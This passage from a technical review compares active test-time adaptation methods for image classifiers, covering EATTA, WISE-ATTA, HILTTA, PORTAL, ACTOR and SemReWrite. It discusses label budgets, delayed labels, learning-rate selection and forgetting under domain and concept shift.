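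Gradient balancing adds to the difficulty. Without smoothing, the weighted labelled gradient has length 2‖g_u‖‖g_l‖/(‖g_u‖ + ‖g_l‖), which is always less than twice the length of the entropy gradient g_u, however large a correction a hard image needs. The smallest-margin rule can fail in the same way, since it treats an image whose top two classes tie at probability 0.03 each like one whose top two tie at 0.50 each.

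To illustrate their argument, Wang and Ding fine-tuned a model on two target points per class from a small artificial dataset. The model reached 93.1% accuracy when the points were close to the source data and 87.1% when they were far away. This single example shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is.

The learning rate may also help explain why uncertain images were less harmful on ImageNet-R, where Wang and Ding set it four times as high as on ImageNet-C. ImageNet-R also has only one shift, so mistakes have less time to build up, and the experiments don't separate these two explanations.

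### Uncertain images with more training

When a model trains on its labels for longer, it can help to label images the model is uncertain about. Gui and colleagues sorted PACS images by the source model's entropy and fine-tuned the model on 300 of them. The highest-entropy images gave a loss of 0.77 on the target styles, compared with 1.88 for the lowest-entropy images. However, the highest-entropy images gave a higher loss on the source style, 0.85 compared with 0.06.

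Among the baselines that chose 300 PACS images in advance, the highest-entropy rule averaged 83.7% accuracy, against 82.1% for random choice. It did better than random choice on paintings (88.0% against 81.2%) but worse on sketches (80.6% against 84.3%). CLUE, which clusters the features and gives uncertain images more weight, had the highest average, 85.2%.

Sarkar, Chakrabartty and Bhanja (2025), in *TAPS*, also label the most uncertain inputs, but they keep the labelled images in a small buffer, so each label can contribute to more than one step. Their method adapts CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Images arrive one at a time, so the method can't wait to see whether a harder one is coming. Instead it uses a moving threshold:

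τ = μ + zσ

Here μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the entropy. The method normally sets z ≈ 1.64 (the top 5% of a normal distribution) and raises it to z ≈ 1.96 (the top 2.5%) when it has used labels too quickly. With μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.4, the threshold would rise from about 1.66 to 1.78. When the buffer is full, the method takes the class with the most images and removes the image that the model predicts best.

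Sarkar and colleagues argue for labelling the images on which entropy minimisation is least reliable. Their evidence is slight. When they skipped the entropy update on the most uncertain 1% of images, accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.06 points on four datasets.

The best image to label therefore probably depends on how long the model will train on it. This is an inference from several experiments, though, and the studies that favour uncertain images also differ from EATTA in their datasets and models. A direct test would vary only the number of steps per label.

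### Choosing the batch

WISE-ATTA, the method that Huzaifa and colleagues proposed in September 2026, labels only a set share r of the batches. It handles each batch as follows:

1. It counts the predictions whose entropy is below 40% of the maximum. This count of confident predictions is the batch's score.
2. It compares the score with those of up to 250 recent batches. If the score is among the top share r̃ of them, the batch gets a label.
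3. In a selected batch, it labels the image with the largest drift.
4. If it has fallen more than one label behind its target, it labels the batch whatever the score.

The share r̃ controls spending. After t batches and u labels, it is

r̃ = r + (rt − u)/50

Suppose r = 0.2 and the method has used 25 labels in the first 100 batches, where an even pace would have used 20. Then r̃ = 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the next batch is labelled only if its score is in the top 10%, rather than the top 20%. The method doesn't require the length of the stream in advance.

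Huzaifa and colleagues compared this schedule with evenly spaced batches and with randomly chosen ones, keeping the same rule for choosing the image. The table gives the error in per cent. The last two columns average ImageNet-R and ImageNet-K over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Batches to label | ImageNet-C, continual, half labelled | ImageNet-C, reset, half labelled | ImageNet-R and K, half labelled | ImageNet-R and K, one in five labelled |
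|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 54.9 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 58.0 |
| Random | 54.9 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| WISE-ATTA's schedule | 54.2 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 55.7 |

Timing matters most when labels are scarce. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-K, the schedule beats even spacing by about 0.6 points when half of the batches are labelled, and by 2.3 points when one in five is. Labelling one batch in five on this schedule does almost as well as labelling half of them at even intervals.

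The smaller differences are close in size to the noise. Different tables in the paper report errors of 65.3%, 64.6% and 64.3% for what appears to be the same configuration, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-K with half of the batches labelled.

The first labels also reduce the error the most. In the budget comparison described earlier, the error fell steeply as the budget rose to one label in every five batches, and barely changed beyond three in every five.

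With one label per batch, WISE-ATTA doesn't have to decide when to request a label, so its 53.3% error on continual ImageNet-C reflects only how it chooses and uses each label. Under the reset protocol, its error was 51.6%, compared with 52.0% for ETA, which uses no labels. With only half of the batches labelled, WISE-ATTA's error was 52.3%, so it had no advantage over ETA.

EATTA's lead over ETA also disappears when labels become less frequent. With one label in every three batches, Wang and Ding measured an error of 56.8% for EATTA on continual ImageNet-C, within 0.1 points of ETA's. With one label in every five batches, EATTA's error rose to 59.0%. EATTA is a reasonable way to choose which image to label, but it still needs a regular supply of labels.

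### Asking when the model is confident

Huzaifa and colleagues spend labels on confident batches, even though the model has presumably got more of those images right. They argue that a confident batch indicates that the model is already reasonably well adapted, so one corrective step is less likely to destabilise it. Within that batch, they label an image on which the model has not yet settled.

With the same budget, scoring batches by their average entropy gave an error about 0.8 points higher than counting confident predictions, averaged over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-K on both networks. Scoring them by the few images with the largest drift gave an error about 0.4 points higher.

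The argument depends on confident predictions being more accurate, and this can fail in several ways. For example, a collapsed model can be confident on every image, so its batches would get the highest scores.

A sudden change to a harder corruption causes a different problem. Confidence drops, but the threshold still reflects the previous, easier corruption. If r = 0.2 and the method is ten labels ahead of its target when the change happens, it may label nothing for about 55 batches, or 3,500 images, just when labels would help most.

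Concept shift is harder still for all four selection rules. Under the rewritten moderation policy, a fine-tuned model could be confident in a post's old grade, with low entropy, little sensitivity to noise and almost no drift. Rules that select uncertain posts would miss such a post, while a random draw would pick a regraded post about one time in five. An operator who suspects that the labelling rule has changed should keep some of the budget for random labels.

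### Labels early in the stream

WISE-ATTA uses more of its labels early in the stream. On ImageNet-K, its label use falls steadily, and on ImageNet-R it peaks between about 10% and 40% of the way through. Huzaifa and colleagues argue that this is desirable because labels help most at the start, when the model is least adapted. An early improvement also benefits every later prediction.

The controls would produce some of this pattern even if early labels were no more useful. The fourth step stops the method from falling more than one label behind an even pace but lets it get well ahead. Entropy minimisation also tends to make predictions more confident over the stream, so early batches may keep beating the scores of those before them. To measure how much the confidence score adds, we would need to compare WISE-ATTA with a schedule that simply labels more of the early batches, because comparisons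 with even spacing and random choice don't test this.

### Batch size

Batch size affects the number of labels, the number of updates and the quality of the normalisation statistics. The table shows WISE-ATTA's error on ImageNet-R, in per cent, with half of the batches labelled.

| Images per batch | Labels, approximately | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 940 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
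| 32 | 470 | 52.1 | 41.9 |
| 64 | 230 | 52.3 | 43.4 |
| 128 | 120 | 53.1 | 45.7 |

The vision transformer does better with smaller batches, which give it more labels and more updates. The ResNet-50 improves as batches shrink to 32 images but gets worse at 16, even though it receives twice as many labels. Sixteen images probably give poor estimates of the batch statistics, which the ResNet-50 relies on and the transformer doesn't use.

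WISE-ATTA's schedule beat even spacing and random choice at every batch size. But the paper lists identical errors for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-K at a batch size of 16. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, so the ImageNet-K results at that size are unreliable.

### Labels that arrive late

In the experiments so far, each label arrives immediately. When labels arrived late on ImageNet-K, WISE-ATTA's error rose slightly on a ResNet-50 but enormously on a vision transformer. The same contrast appears on ImageNet-R, where a delay of 200 batches (12,800 images) raised the ResNet-50's error only from 52.3% to 54.6%.

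The table gives the vision transformer's error in per cent, with half of the batches labelled.

| Delay in batches | ImageNet-R, EATTA | ImageNet-R, WISE-ATTA | ImageNet-K, EATTA | ImageNet-K, WISE-ATTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.0 | 43.4 | 60.3 | 58.0 |
| 50 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 81.3 | 67.9 |
| 100 | 54.6 | 57.8 | 85.8 | 71.9 |
| 150 | 70.1 | 62.9 | 88.3 | 92.2 |
| 200 | 70.7 | 70.5 | 89.1 | 93.0 |

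In Wang and Ding's tests, the same kind of transformer has an error of 56.0% on ImageNet-R and 70.6% on ImageNet-K without adaptation. With a delay of 100 batches, WISE-ATTA has a higher error than this unadapted model on both datasets.

Some loss is unavoidable, because labels requested near the end of the stream never arrive in time. On ImageNet-R, which has about 470 batches, a delay of 200 batches rules out labels requested in the last 40% or so of the stream. But the same method did much better on ImageNet-K with no labels, so missing labels can't explain an error of 93.0%, and the delayed updates must have done harm. Requesting labels early, as WISE-ATTA does, is not the main cause, because the error still rose from 59.0% to 89.9% with evenly spaced labels. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest giving older labels less weight, or predicting the model's future state when choosing what to label.

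Each of these streams shifts only once, so a late label still describes the current kind of data. If the data keep changing, the label may be out of date by the time it arrives. *DT-GOL* (2026), a paper on learning from data streams, calls the period after a new concept arrives but before its labels do the "blind adaptation zone". During that period, a drift detector that depends on labels cannot detect the change, and a model that updates continuously has no labels from the new concept to learn from.

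In time-series forecasting, a forecast for the next 24 hours can't be fully checked until those hours have passed. *Training on the Future* (2026) re-examined adaptation methods under realistic delays in receiving the true values. With no delay, one method, COSA, made 487 updates from partly revealed true values on one dataset and 1,951 on another. With any delay, it made none at its default batch size. A test that supplies true values immediately can therefore include updates that a method couldn't make in use.

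A method can avoid the damage from late labels by not training on them. ACTOR, the method in *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), keeps the vision-language model frozen and stores each labelled image in a memory. For an uncertain input, it finds the two nearest labelled images. If they share a label and are close enough to the input, ACTOR predicts that label. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction and requests a label to use on later inputs.

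With a vision transformer, ACTOR raised CLIP's average accuracy from 61.9% to 70.7% on ten datasets and from 58.5% to 60.5% on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Across all 15 datasets, it was 2.5 points more accurate than a method that used the same labels to tune CLIP's text prompts by gradient descent.

Because the encoder never changes, a label that arrives thousands of inputs late still matches the stored features. The delay affects only the predictions made before the label arrives, provided the labelling rule stays the same. By default, though, ACTOR's labels arrive only one input after the request, a much shorter delay than the 200 batches that Huzaifa and colleagues tested.

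## Should labels train the model, or judge and correct it?

ACTOR uses labels to correct individual predictions and never changes the network. An operator who doesn't know which learning rate to use, or whether adaptation is helping at all, can also compare the options on a few labelled inputs and keep the best one.

### Choosing a learning rate

Nobody can tune test-time adaptation in advance, because the target data haven't arrived yet. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation*, Li, Su and colleagues (2024) ran TENT on ImageNet-C under the continual protocol with seven learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.005. The best rate gave an error of 63.0%, but the worst gave 95.2%, which is higher than the 82.0% error of the source model without adaptation.

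Their method, HILTTA (human-in-the-loop test-time adaptation), picks the rate while the stream runs. On ImageNet-C it uses about two labels per batch of 64 and handles each batch as follows:

1. The current model predicts the class of every image.
2. People label a few images that differ from one another and on which the model's top two classes are close.
3. Seven copies of the model each take the unlabelled update (entropy minimisation, for TENT) with a different learning rate.
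4. Each copy gets two penalties, its cross-entropy on the labelled images and the distance between its predictions on them and the source model's. HILTTA rescales each penalty to run from 0 to 1 across the copies, then adds the two.
5. HILTTA averages this score with the scores from earlier batches and keeps the copy with the lowest average.
6. The chosen copy trains on the labelled images.

Suppose three copies have cross-entropies of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, and distances from the source model of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The rescaled cross-entropies are 1, 0.33 and 0, and the rescaled distances are 0, 0.2 and 1. The totals are 1, 0.53 and 1. The second copy is selected because it has the lowest total, although the third fits the labels best, because the third is too far from the source model.

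Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The table gives TENT's error in per cent.

| Use of the labels | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| None (average over the seven rates) | 73.1 | 27.8 |
| Choose the rate by cross-entropy alone | 90.5 | 21.4 |
| Choose by cross-entropy and distance from the source | 66.0 | 17.8 |
| Also average the scores over batches | 62.6 | 17.8 |
| Also train the chosen copy on the labels | 58.4 | 15.9 |

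Using labels only to choose the rate lowered the error on ImageNet-C to 62.6%, slightly below the error with the best fixed rate. Training on the same labels lowered it by another 4.3 points.

Choosing by cross-entropy alone worked very badly on ImageNet-C, probably because the copy that best suits the current corruption can be a poor starting point for the next. More labels don't solve this, since a rule that compared the copies' accuracy using every label in the stream had higher error than HILTTA, at 60.8% against 58.4% on ImageNet-C and 48.0% against 30.5% on CIFAR-100-C.

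Training on labels doesn't make up for a badly chosen rate either. Under the same labelling protocol, error ranged from 58.5% to 95.0% across fixed rates. Choosing the copy with the lowest entropy, which needs no labels, gave 94.7% error. This is unsurprising, since a collapsed model has very low entropy.

HILTTA costs more computation, because it updates seven copies. On CIFAR-10-C, adaptation took 8.7 milliseconds per image instead of 0.6, which is still little next to the several seconds a person needs to label an image. With labels on only every tenth batch, 0.3% of the images, the error was 18.6%. (A separate table in the paper gives 17.1% for what appears to be the same setting.)

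### When classes arrive in blocks

Sometimes the update itself is the problem, whatever its learning rate. For example, recomputing the normalisation statistics from each batch produces most of TENT's gain on CIFAR-10-C, but it relies on each batch containing a mixture of classes.

Suppose a feature channel has the value 2 for dogs and 0 for six other classes. In a balanced batch its mean is about 0.29, so subtracting the mean gives 1.71 for dogs and −0.29 for the other classes. In a batch of only dogs the mean is 2, so every dog gets 0. In a batch of only horses, every horse also gets 0, so the channel can no longer distinguish dogs from horses.

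Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, tested a fixed adaptation called BN+flip on PACS, using a ResNet-50 trained on the photographs. BN+flip recomputes the batch-norm statistics for each batch and averages the class scores for each image and its mirror image, with no loss or gradient step. It worked well when the three other styles arrived one after another or mixed together. But when the images arrived grouped by class, its accuracy was 22.58%, against 50.88% for the unchanged model.

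PORTAL uses a few labels to decide which predictions to release for each batch. On the same class-by-class stream it reached 51.28%, only 0.4 points better than leaving the model unchanged. Nearly all of its benefit therefore comes from avoiding the damage that updates can do.

### One label scores every candidate

PORTAL compares several candidates, each a complete rule for making predictions. The main experiments use four: the unchanged model, recomputed statistics, mirror-image averaging, and the last two together. All four fix their predictions before anyone supplies a label, so a single label scores all of them. If two candidates predict "dog" for an image, the other two predict "horse", and the label is "dog", the first two are right and the others are wrong. If all four agree on an image, its label doesn't help choose between them.

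PORTAL groups images by their pattern of predictions and counts the true classes seen in each group. Its estimate of a candidate's accuracy is

A = Σ w × π

where the sum runs over the groups, w is the group's share of the images to be predicted, and π is the estimated probability that the candidate's class is correct in that group.

Suppose 20% of the images fall in a group where one candidate predicts "dog" and a rival predicts "horse". The label counts in that group, including small starting counts, are 5 for dog, 1 for horse and 1 for other classes. If the two candidates agree everywhere else, the first candidate's estimated accuracy is higher by 0.2 × (5 − 1)/7, or about 11 percentage points.

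PORTAL then checks whether the rival could still take the lead. If the next k labels in this group were all "horse", the lead would be 0.2 × (4 − k)/(7 + k), which becomes negative only from the fifth label. If the budget allows only three more labels, they cannot change the choice, so PORTAL stops requesting them. A second rule stops requests when an upper limit on the expected gain falls below a set price per label, but removing that rule made no difference at the price Zhang and colleagues mainly used.

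Stopping this way takes fewer labels than waiting for statistical confidence. With four candidates on PACS, PORTAL used 140 labels and reached 59.35% accuracy, while a rule that required statistical confidence before stopping used 393 labels and reached 59.39%.

### How much choosing can gain

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the accuracy from picking the best of the four candidates for each batch, judged on all the true labels, so no method of choosing among them could score higher.

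| | Unchanged model | BN+flip throughout | PORTAL | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 57.5 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 33.0 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 56.0 |

PORTAL used about 612 labels on CIFAR-10-C. Another method, which labelled the images on which the candidates' probabilities differed most and then counted errors, used 7,065 labels to reach 79.2% accuracy. BN+flip beat both without labels. The labels were meant to protect against a failure that did not occur on these streams.

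Even a perfect choice among these four candidates adds only about 1.5 points to BN+flip. SimATTA, which trains on its labels, has a published accuracy of 83.1% on CIFAR-10-C, which is higher than a perfect choice could reach, and 55.9% on CIFAR-100-C, which is about equal to it. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different sets of test images.

Using labels to choose when to apply a candidate helps more when the candidate improves some batches and worsens others. In another PACS run, always using a candidate based on mirror images lost 5.80 points relative to the unchanged predictions. Using it only when it made fewer errors on three labelled images per batch gained 2.26 points. On VLCS, the same rule reduced the loss from 11.26 points to 0.35, still slightly worse than never using the candidate. On ImageNet-C, with EATTA as the base model, choosing cut the error by 0.59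 points, but always using the alternative would have cut it by 1.41.

Some of these gains come from the labelled images, for which people have supplied the right answer. Excluding those images lowers the PACS gain from 2.26 to 1.79 points. The effect was much stronger on Office-Home with three labels for every eight images. Accuracy rose by 1.37 points over whole batches but by only 0.06 points on the unlabelled images. When the choice applied to the next batch, accuracy fell by 0.09 points.

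### When more labels make the choice worse

A labelled sample can favour the wrong candidate. Let Δ be the better candidate's true lead in accuracy, b the bias in the labelled sample, and σ the standard deviation of the difference on one label. With m labels, the chance of choosing the worse candidate is approximately

Φ(−√m (Δ + b)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the true lead is 5 points and exactly one of the two candidates is right on about a quarter of images, so σ ≈ 0.5. The second column assumes that the labelled images favour the worse candidate by 8 points more than typical images do.

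| Labels | Chance of a wrong choice, no bias | Chance of a wrong choice, biased sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 55% |
| 100 | 16% | 73% |
| 400 | 2% | 88% |

The two uses of a label can conflict, because the best images for training may be unusual, while judging the model requires images that represent the stream. PORTAL accounts for this by weighting each group of images by its share of the stream. This works only if the labelled images in a group resemble the rest of the group.

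Small batches can also mislead by chance. Zhang and colleagues examined 655 PACS batches and drew labels at random from the half of each batch set aside for labelling. In 153 batches, that half favoured a different candidate from the other half. In those batches, raising the limit from one label to ten increased the error due to wrong choices from 4.4 to 6.5 points. In the 404 batches where the two halves agreed, the same change cut that error from 11.4 to 2.6 points.

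Old labels become misleading under concept shift. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues abruptly changed the correct labels while every candidate's predictions stayed the same. The version that retained all its past counts requested no new labels and kept its old choice, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Multiplying the old counts by 0.9 at each step restored accuracy to 67.7%. The researchers also reserve some labels for periodic checks.

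### Judging first, then training

A label can both judge and train a model if the method uses it for judging first. Zhang and colleagues tested this on PACS by adding a candidate that learns during the stream. The candidate keeps the network frozen and adds a correction to BN+flip's class scores for each new image. It bases the correction on the gaps between the true labels and BN+flip's probabilities for earlier labelled images, giving more weight to images with features similar to the new one's.

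| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BN+flip throughout | 59.68 |
| Learning candidate throughout | 73.03 |
| PORTAL, choosing between predictions | 72.64 |
| Choosing by errors on randomly labelled images | 65.91 |

Each of the three methods that used labels had 393, just under 5% of the stream. PORTAL trained on all 393 but needed only 71 for its decisions. Training on the labels produced the whole gain of about 13 points, and choosing between candidates slightly reduced it. A poor selection method lost more than half of the gain.

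The experiment assumes that the operator knows when the style changes, because the learning candidate starts over with each new style.

An update can also raise accuracy on the current batch but lower it on later ones. Zhang and colleagues ran two copies of the learning classifier on the same future images and labels, and undid a single update in one of them. Keeping the update raised accuracy on the current batch by 0.23 points and lowered it on the next batch by 0.20. HILTTA addresses the same problem with a penalty for moving away from the source model.

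### Correcting predictions from stored labels

ACTOR overrides an uncertain prediction only if the two nearest stored images agree on a label and their average cosine similarity to the new image is above 0.85. Bang and colleagues tested both conditions on five datasets, using the same labelled images in every test. Their starting point was TDA, a label-free method that stores the features of earlier predictions.

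| Rule for reusing labels | Accuracy (%) | Share of corrections that spoiled a right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TDA, no labels | 65.3 | – |
| Copy the nearest label | 67.0 | 15.0 |
| Majority vote of the five nearest | 67.2 | 13.7 |
| Two nearest must be close | 67.3 | 13.6 |
| Two nearest must agree | 68.8 | 12.0 |
| Both conditions (ACTOR) | 69.5 | 5.3 |

Each condition alone still spoils many right answers, but together they cut the harm by more than half.

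The gain varies widely between datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, ACTOR raised CLIP's accuracy from 44.3% to 80.6%. The average gain over all ten datasets is 8.7 points, but it drops to 5.7 without EuroSAT. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs in the ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 59.7%. A 10% labelling budget there gives about one label per class, so two neighbouring stored images seldom share a label.

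Bang and colleagues also gave the same labels to methods that train CLIP's text prompts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| | Ten varied datasets | Four shifted versions of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no labels | 61.9 | 58.5 |
| One prompt update per label | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| Repeated updates on stored labels | 69.0 | 56.2 |
| ACTOR | 70.7 | 60.5 |

Repeated training helped on the varied datasets but left the model worse than plain CLIP on the shifted ImageNet sets. Prompt training changes only a small part of the model, so these results don't show how ACTOR would compare with training a classifier head or the normalisation layers.

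Late labels harm ACTOR less than they harm methods that train on them. Delaying each label by up to 1,000 images left ACTOR's accuracy almost unchanged at about 43% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50,000 images. On a set of about 1,700 texture photographs, accuracy fell from 46% to 42%. In the worst cases ACTOR only lost its advantage over the method it was correcting, whereas late updates in WISE-ATTA made a vision transformer perform worse than it did without adaptation.

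### When the budget runs out

Each use of labels leaves the model in a different position once the labels stop.

ACTOR keeps its stored examples and its main rule. For uncertain images that fail the rule, it falls back on a looser one, copying the label of the nearest stored example if that class is among the model's five most probable. This fallback doesn't check how close the stored example is. The top-five requirement rules out 995 of 1,000 classes, but only five of EuroSAT's ten. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall when ACTOR relies on this fallback.

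ACTOR can also use up its labels early, because it requests one for every uncertain image it can't correct. If the data change after that, its memory may hold nothing relevant. By contrast, Huzaifa and colleagues control how WISE-ATTA uses its labels across the stream.

If labels stopped arriving, HILTTA would have to keep the last learning rate it chose, as it does between labelled batches. The unlabelled updates would continue, and nothing would detect a rate that had become harmful. PORTAL would keep choosing from its old counts, which is safe only while the correct labels within each group stay the same. In both cases the operator could reduce the risk by stopping the updates or returning to the unchanged model.

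A model trained on labels keeps what it learns in its weights, so it needs no further labels for similar inputs. Continued unlabelled updates can erode this benefit by building up errors again. It would therefore be sensible to hold back a small share of the labels for later checks, even in a method that uses labels mainly for training. PORTAL used only 18% of its labels to make its decisions on PACS, and it then trained on those labels too.

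## What happens to performance on earlier data?

Adapting a model to the current stream can lower its accuracy on the source data and on conditions that ended weeks ago but may return. Researchers call this loss forgetting. An operator can hold back some labels to check whether the model still works on the current stream, but those labels don't measure forgetting.

### Three kinds of loss

An update can cost a model three different things:

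- Accuracy on source data. A driving system that has adapted to fog may misclassify images taken in clear weather.
- Accuracy on earlier parts of the stream. A model that adapted first to paintings and then to sketches may get worse at paintings.
- Agreement with old labels that a new policy has replaced. After a moderation policy changes, a model that still gives the old grades is wrong, so the operator wants this loss.

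A driving system has to stay accurate on clear images because clear weather will return. A hospital that has permanently replaced its scanner may not need accuracy on images from the old one. Losses on earlier data whose correct answers have since changed have to be measured separately from these two cases, because a method that prevents all forgetting would also preserve the obsolete answers.

*Kaizen* (Tang, Qendro and colleagues, 2023) defines forgetting as a model's best accuracy on an earlier task minus its final accuracy on that task, averaged over every task except the last. If accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 70% on paintings and from a peak of 75% to 73% on cartoons, forgetting is 6 points.

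Most studies of test-time adaptation report only the accuracy on each batch as it arrives. They don't retest the model on earlier data, so they can't measure forgetting.

### Testing again after the PACS stream

After the PACS stream ended, Gui and colleagues tested again, measuring each final model's accuracy (in per cent) on all four styles.

| | Photographs (source) | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
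|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 99.70 | 59.38 | 28.03 | 42.91 |
| Recomputed normalisation statistics | 98.74 | 68.07 | 64.85 | 54.57 |
| TENT, one step per batch | 97.60 | 66.85 | 64.08 | 42.58 |
| TENT, ten steps per batch | 62.63 | 34.52 | 40.57 | 13.59 |
| EATA | 98.62 | 66.50 | 62.46 | 48.18 |
| SimATTA, fewer than 300 labels | 98.80 | 84.47 | 82.25 | 81.52 |
| SimATTA, up to 500 labels | 98.62 | 88.33 | 83.49 | 83.74 |

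With ten steps per batch, TENT lost 37 points on the photographs. It also lost much of what it had gained on the stream, with accuracy on paintings falling from 67.38% while they were arriving to 34.52% at the end. With one step per batch it forgot very little, and it did poorly on sketches mostly because it failed to learn them.

With fewer than 300 labels, SimATTA lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on the photographs. Its accuracy on the earlier styles was higher in the final test than during the stream, rising from 76.86% to 84.47% on paintings and from 70.90% to 82.25% on cartoons. Part of this rise comes from how the two figures are measured. The accuracy during the stream includes predictions that the model made before it had many labels. The final test also uses the same images as the stream, including the labelled ones, although these make up less than 4% of the total.

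Some apparent forgetting comes from recomputing normalisation statistics rather than from learning. On VLCS, the source model classified every image in its own source collection correctly. Recomputing the statistics on test batches reduced accuracy to 85.16%, and one-step TENT, which recomputes the same statistics, reached 84.73%. The entropy steps therefore account for less than half a point of the roughly 15-point loss. An operator could recover most of the lost accuracy by restoring the saved source statistics, provided they knew when source-like images had returned.

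### Stand-ins for the source data

The simplest way to prevent a model from forgetting source data is to keep training on some of it, but a deployed model often comes without its training set. SimATTA instead trains on a store of images that the frozen source model classifies confidently.

Gui and colleagues reason that a well-trained source model can act as a labelling rule for the source data, so the images it labels confidently, together with their pseudo-labels, should approximate a sample of that data. The weak step is assuming that these images resemble source data, because a model can also be confident about an unfamiliar image.

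Their theory bounds the source error as well as the target error. With the symbols used earlier, the source error exceeds the lowest one possible by at most

(1 − w₀)A + B √( w₀²/λ₀ + (1 − w₀)²/(1 − λ₀) )

The first term of the bound on target error is w₀A, so putting more weight on the stand-ins lowers the first term of one bound and raises that of the other. The table continues the earlier example with the larger shift (A = 0.3, B = 0.1, and stand-ins making up 90% of the training sample).

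| Weight on the stand-ins | Bound on target error | Bound on source error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 | 0.616 |
| 0.28 (best for the target) | 0.314 | 0.446 |
| 0.9 (equal to their share) | 0.370 | 0.130 |

Increasing the weight from 0.28 to 0.9 raises the target bound by 0.056 and lowers the source bound by 0.316. An operator who cares about both would accept that trade-off.

Gui and colleagues also prove that adding the stand-ins to the training data allows a smaller bound on source error than training on labelled target images alone. The proof requires the stand-ins to be closer to the source data than the stream as a whole. Like their theorem on target error, it compares upper bounds rather than the errors themselves.

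One experiment on PACS retrained the model on 2,000 images, either those with the lowest entropy or those with the highest, and measured the loss on source and target data.

| Images chosen | Loss on source | Loss on target |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Highest entropy | 2.51 | 0.34 |

The low-entropy images gave a much lower source loss. This is better evidence that they resemble source data than the earlier fine-tuning experiment. Fine-tuning on images that the model already classifies confidently hardly changes the model, so the source loss would stay low whether or not those images resembled source data.

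In another experiment, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 images and varied the share of stand-ins. A small share worked well on the target styles but noticeably raised the source error, and a fairly high share gave the lowest combined error.

Accuracy on photographs fell to between 93.71% and 96.69% for the baselines that trained on 300 labelled target images without stand-ins, depending on how they chose the images. SimATTA kept 98.89%, averaged over two stream orders. The best baseline was slightly more accurate than SimATTA on the three target styles, so preserving accuracy on photographs may slightly reduce accuracy on the target styles. However, these methods differ in more than their use of stand-ins.

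### More labels, more forgetting

A label is reliable evidence about one input, but training on it changes weights that the model also uses for other inputs. In *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss of performance when the meanings of classes change.

The benchmark uses four image collections. The images stay the same, but a revised labelling rule splits a class, merges several, moves the boundary between two, adds one, or redefines a few. The starting model is CLIP. Every method that learns from labels gets the same 1 to 16 newly labelled images for each changed concept.

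The paper divides the test images by whether the revision changed their correct label, and gives each group its own score:

- Rewrite accuracy (RA) is the share of images with a changed label that the model classifies correctly under the new rule.
- Preservation accuracy (PA) is the share of images with an unchanged label that it classifies correctly.

The table gives both scores, in per cent, for fine-tuning the whole network and for SemReWrite, the method that Lamaakal and colleagues propose.

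| New labels per changed concept | Full fine-tuning, RA | Full fine-tuning, PA | SemReWrite, RA | SemReWrite, PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.2 | 84.8 | 79.2 | 94.0 |
| 2 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 93.7 |
| 4 | 84.7 | 80.1 | 88.9 | 93.4 |
| 8 | 88.2 | 77.0 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| 16 | 90.1 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

As the number of labels per concept increased from 1 to 16, full fine-tuning gained 15.9 points on the changed images and lost 10.6 on the unchanged ones. Overall accuracy therefore rises only if the revision changes the labels of more than 40% of images. If it changes only 20%, as with the rewritten moderation policy, overall accuracy falls from 82.7% to 77.4%. Accuracy on the unchanged images probably falls because all the new labels belong to changed concepts, so nothing in the training set reinforces the others.

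SemReWrite keeps CLIP's encoders frozen and learns a small correction to the image features. It also receives a written description of the old and new rules and a pool of unlabelled images. For each image it estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the revision is to affect it, and applies the correction in proportion. Three of its losses do most of the work:

- Cross-entropy on the new labels teaches the revised rule.
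- A preservation loss makes the new model match the old one on the unlabelled images, counting only concepts whose definition is unchanged and giving more weight to images that the revision probably doesn't affect.
- An erasing loss lowers the probability of the old class on labelled images whose answer has changed.

The preservation loss trains the model to reproduce the old model's predictions, so it is not a self-supervised objective. An ablation shows its effect. The comparison with two standard remedies for forgetting, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and replay, shows what happens when a method doesn't separate valid answers from obsolete ones. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and replay retrains on stored examples. The last column measures how far obsolete answers persist, so lower is better. Every method that learns from labels had four labels per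 changed concept.

| | RA | PA | Obsolete answers retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no update | 51.6 | 94.2 | 41.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.7 | 80.1 | 13.6 |
| EWC | 73.8 | 92.4 | 27.1 |
| Replay | 78.4 | 91.0 | 21.9 |
| SemReWrite without the preservation loss | 90.2 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| SemReWrite | 88.9 | 93.4 | 7.9 |

Without the preservation loss, SemReWrite damages performance on unchanged concepts as much as ordinary fine-tuning does. Adding the loss raises preservation accuracy by 14.4 points and lowers rewrite accuracy by only 1.3. The model learns the new rule from the labels, while the unlabelled images preserve the rest of its behaviour.

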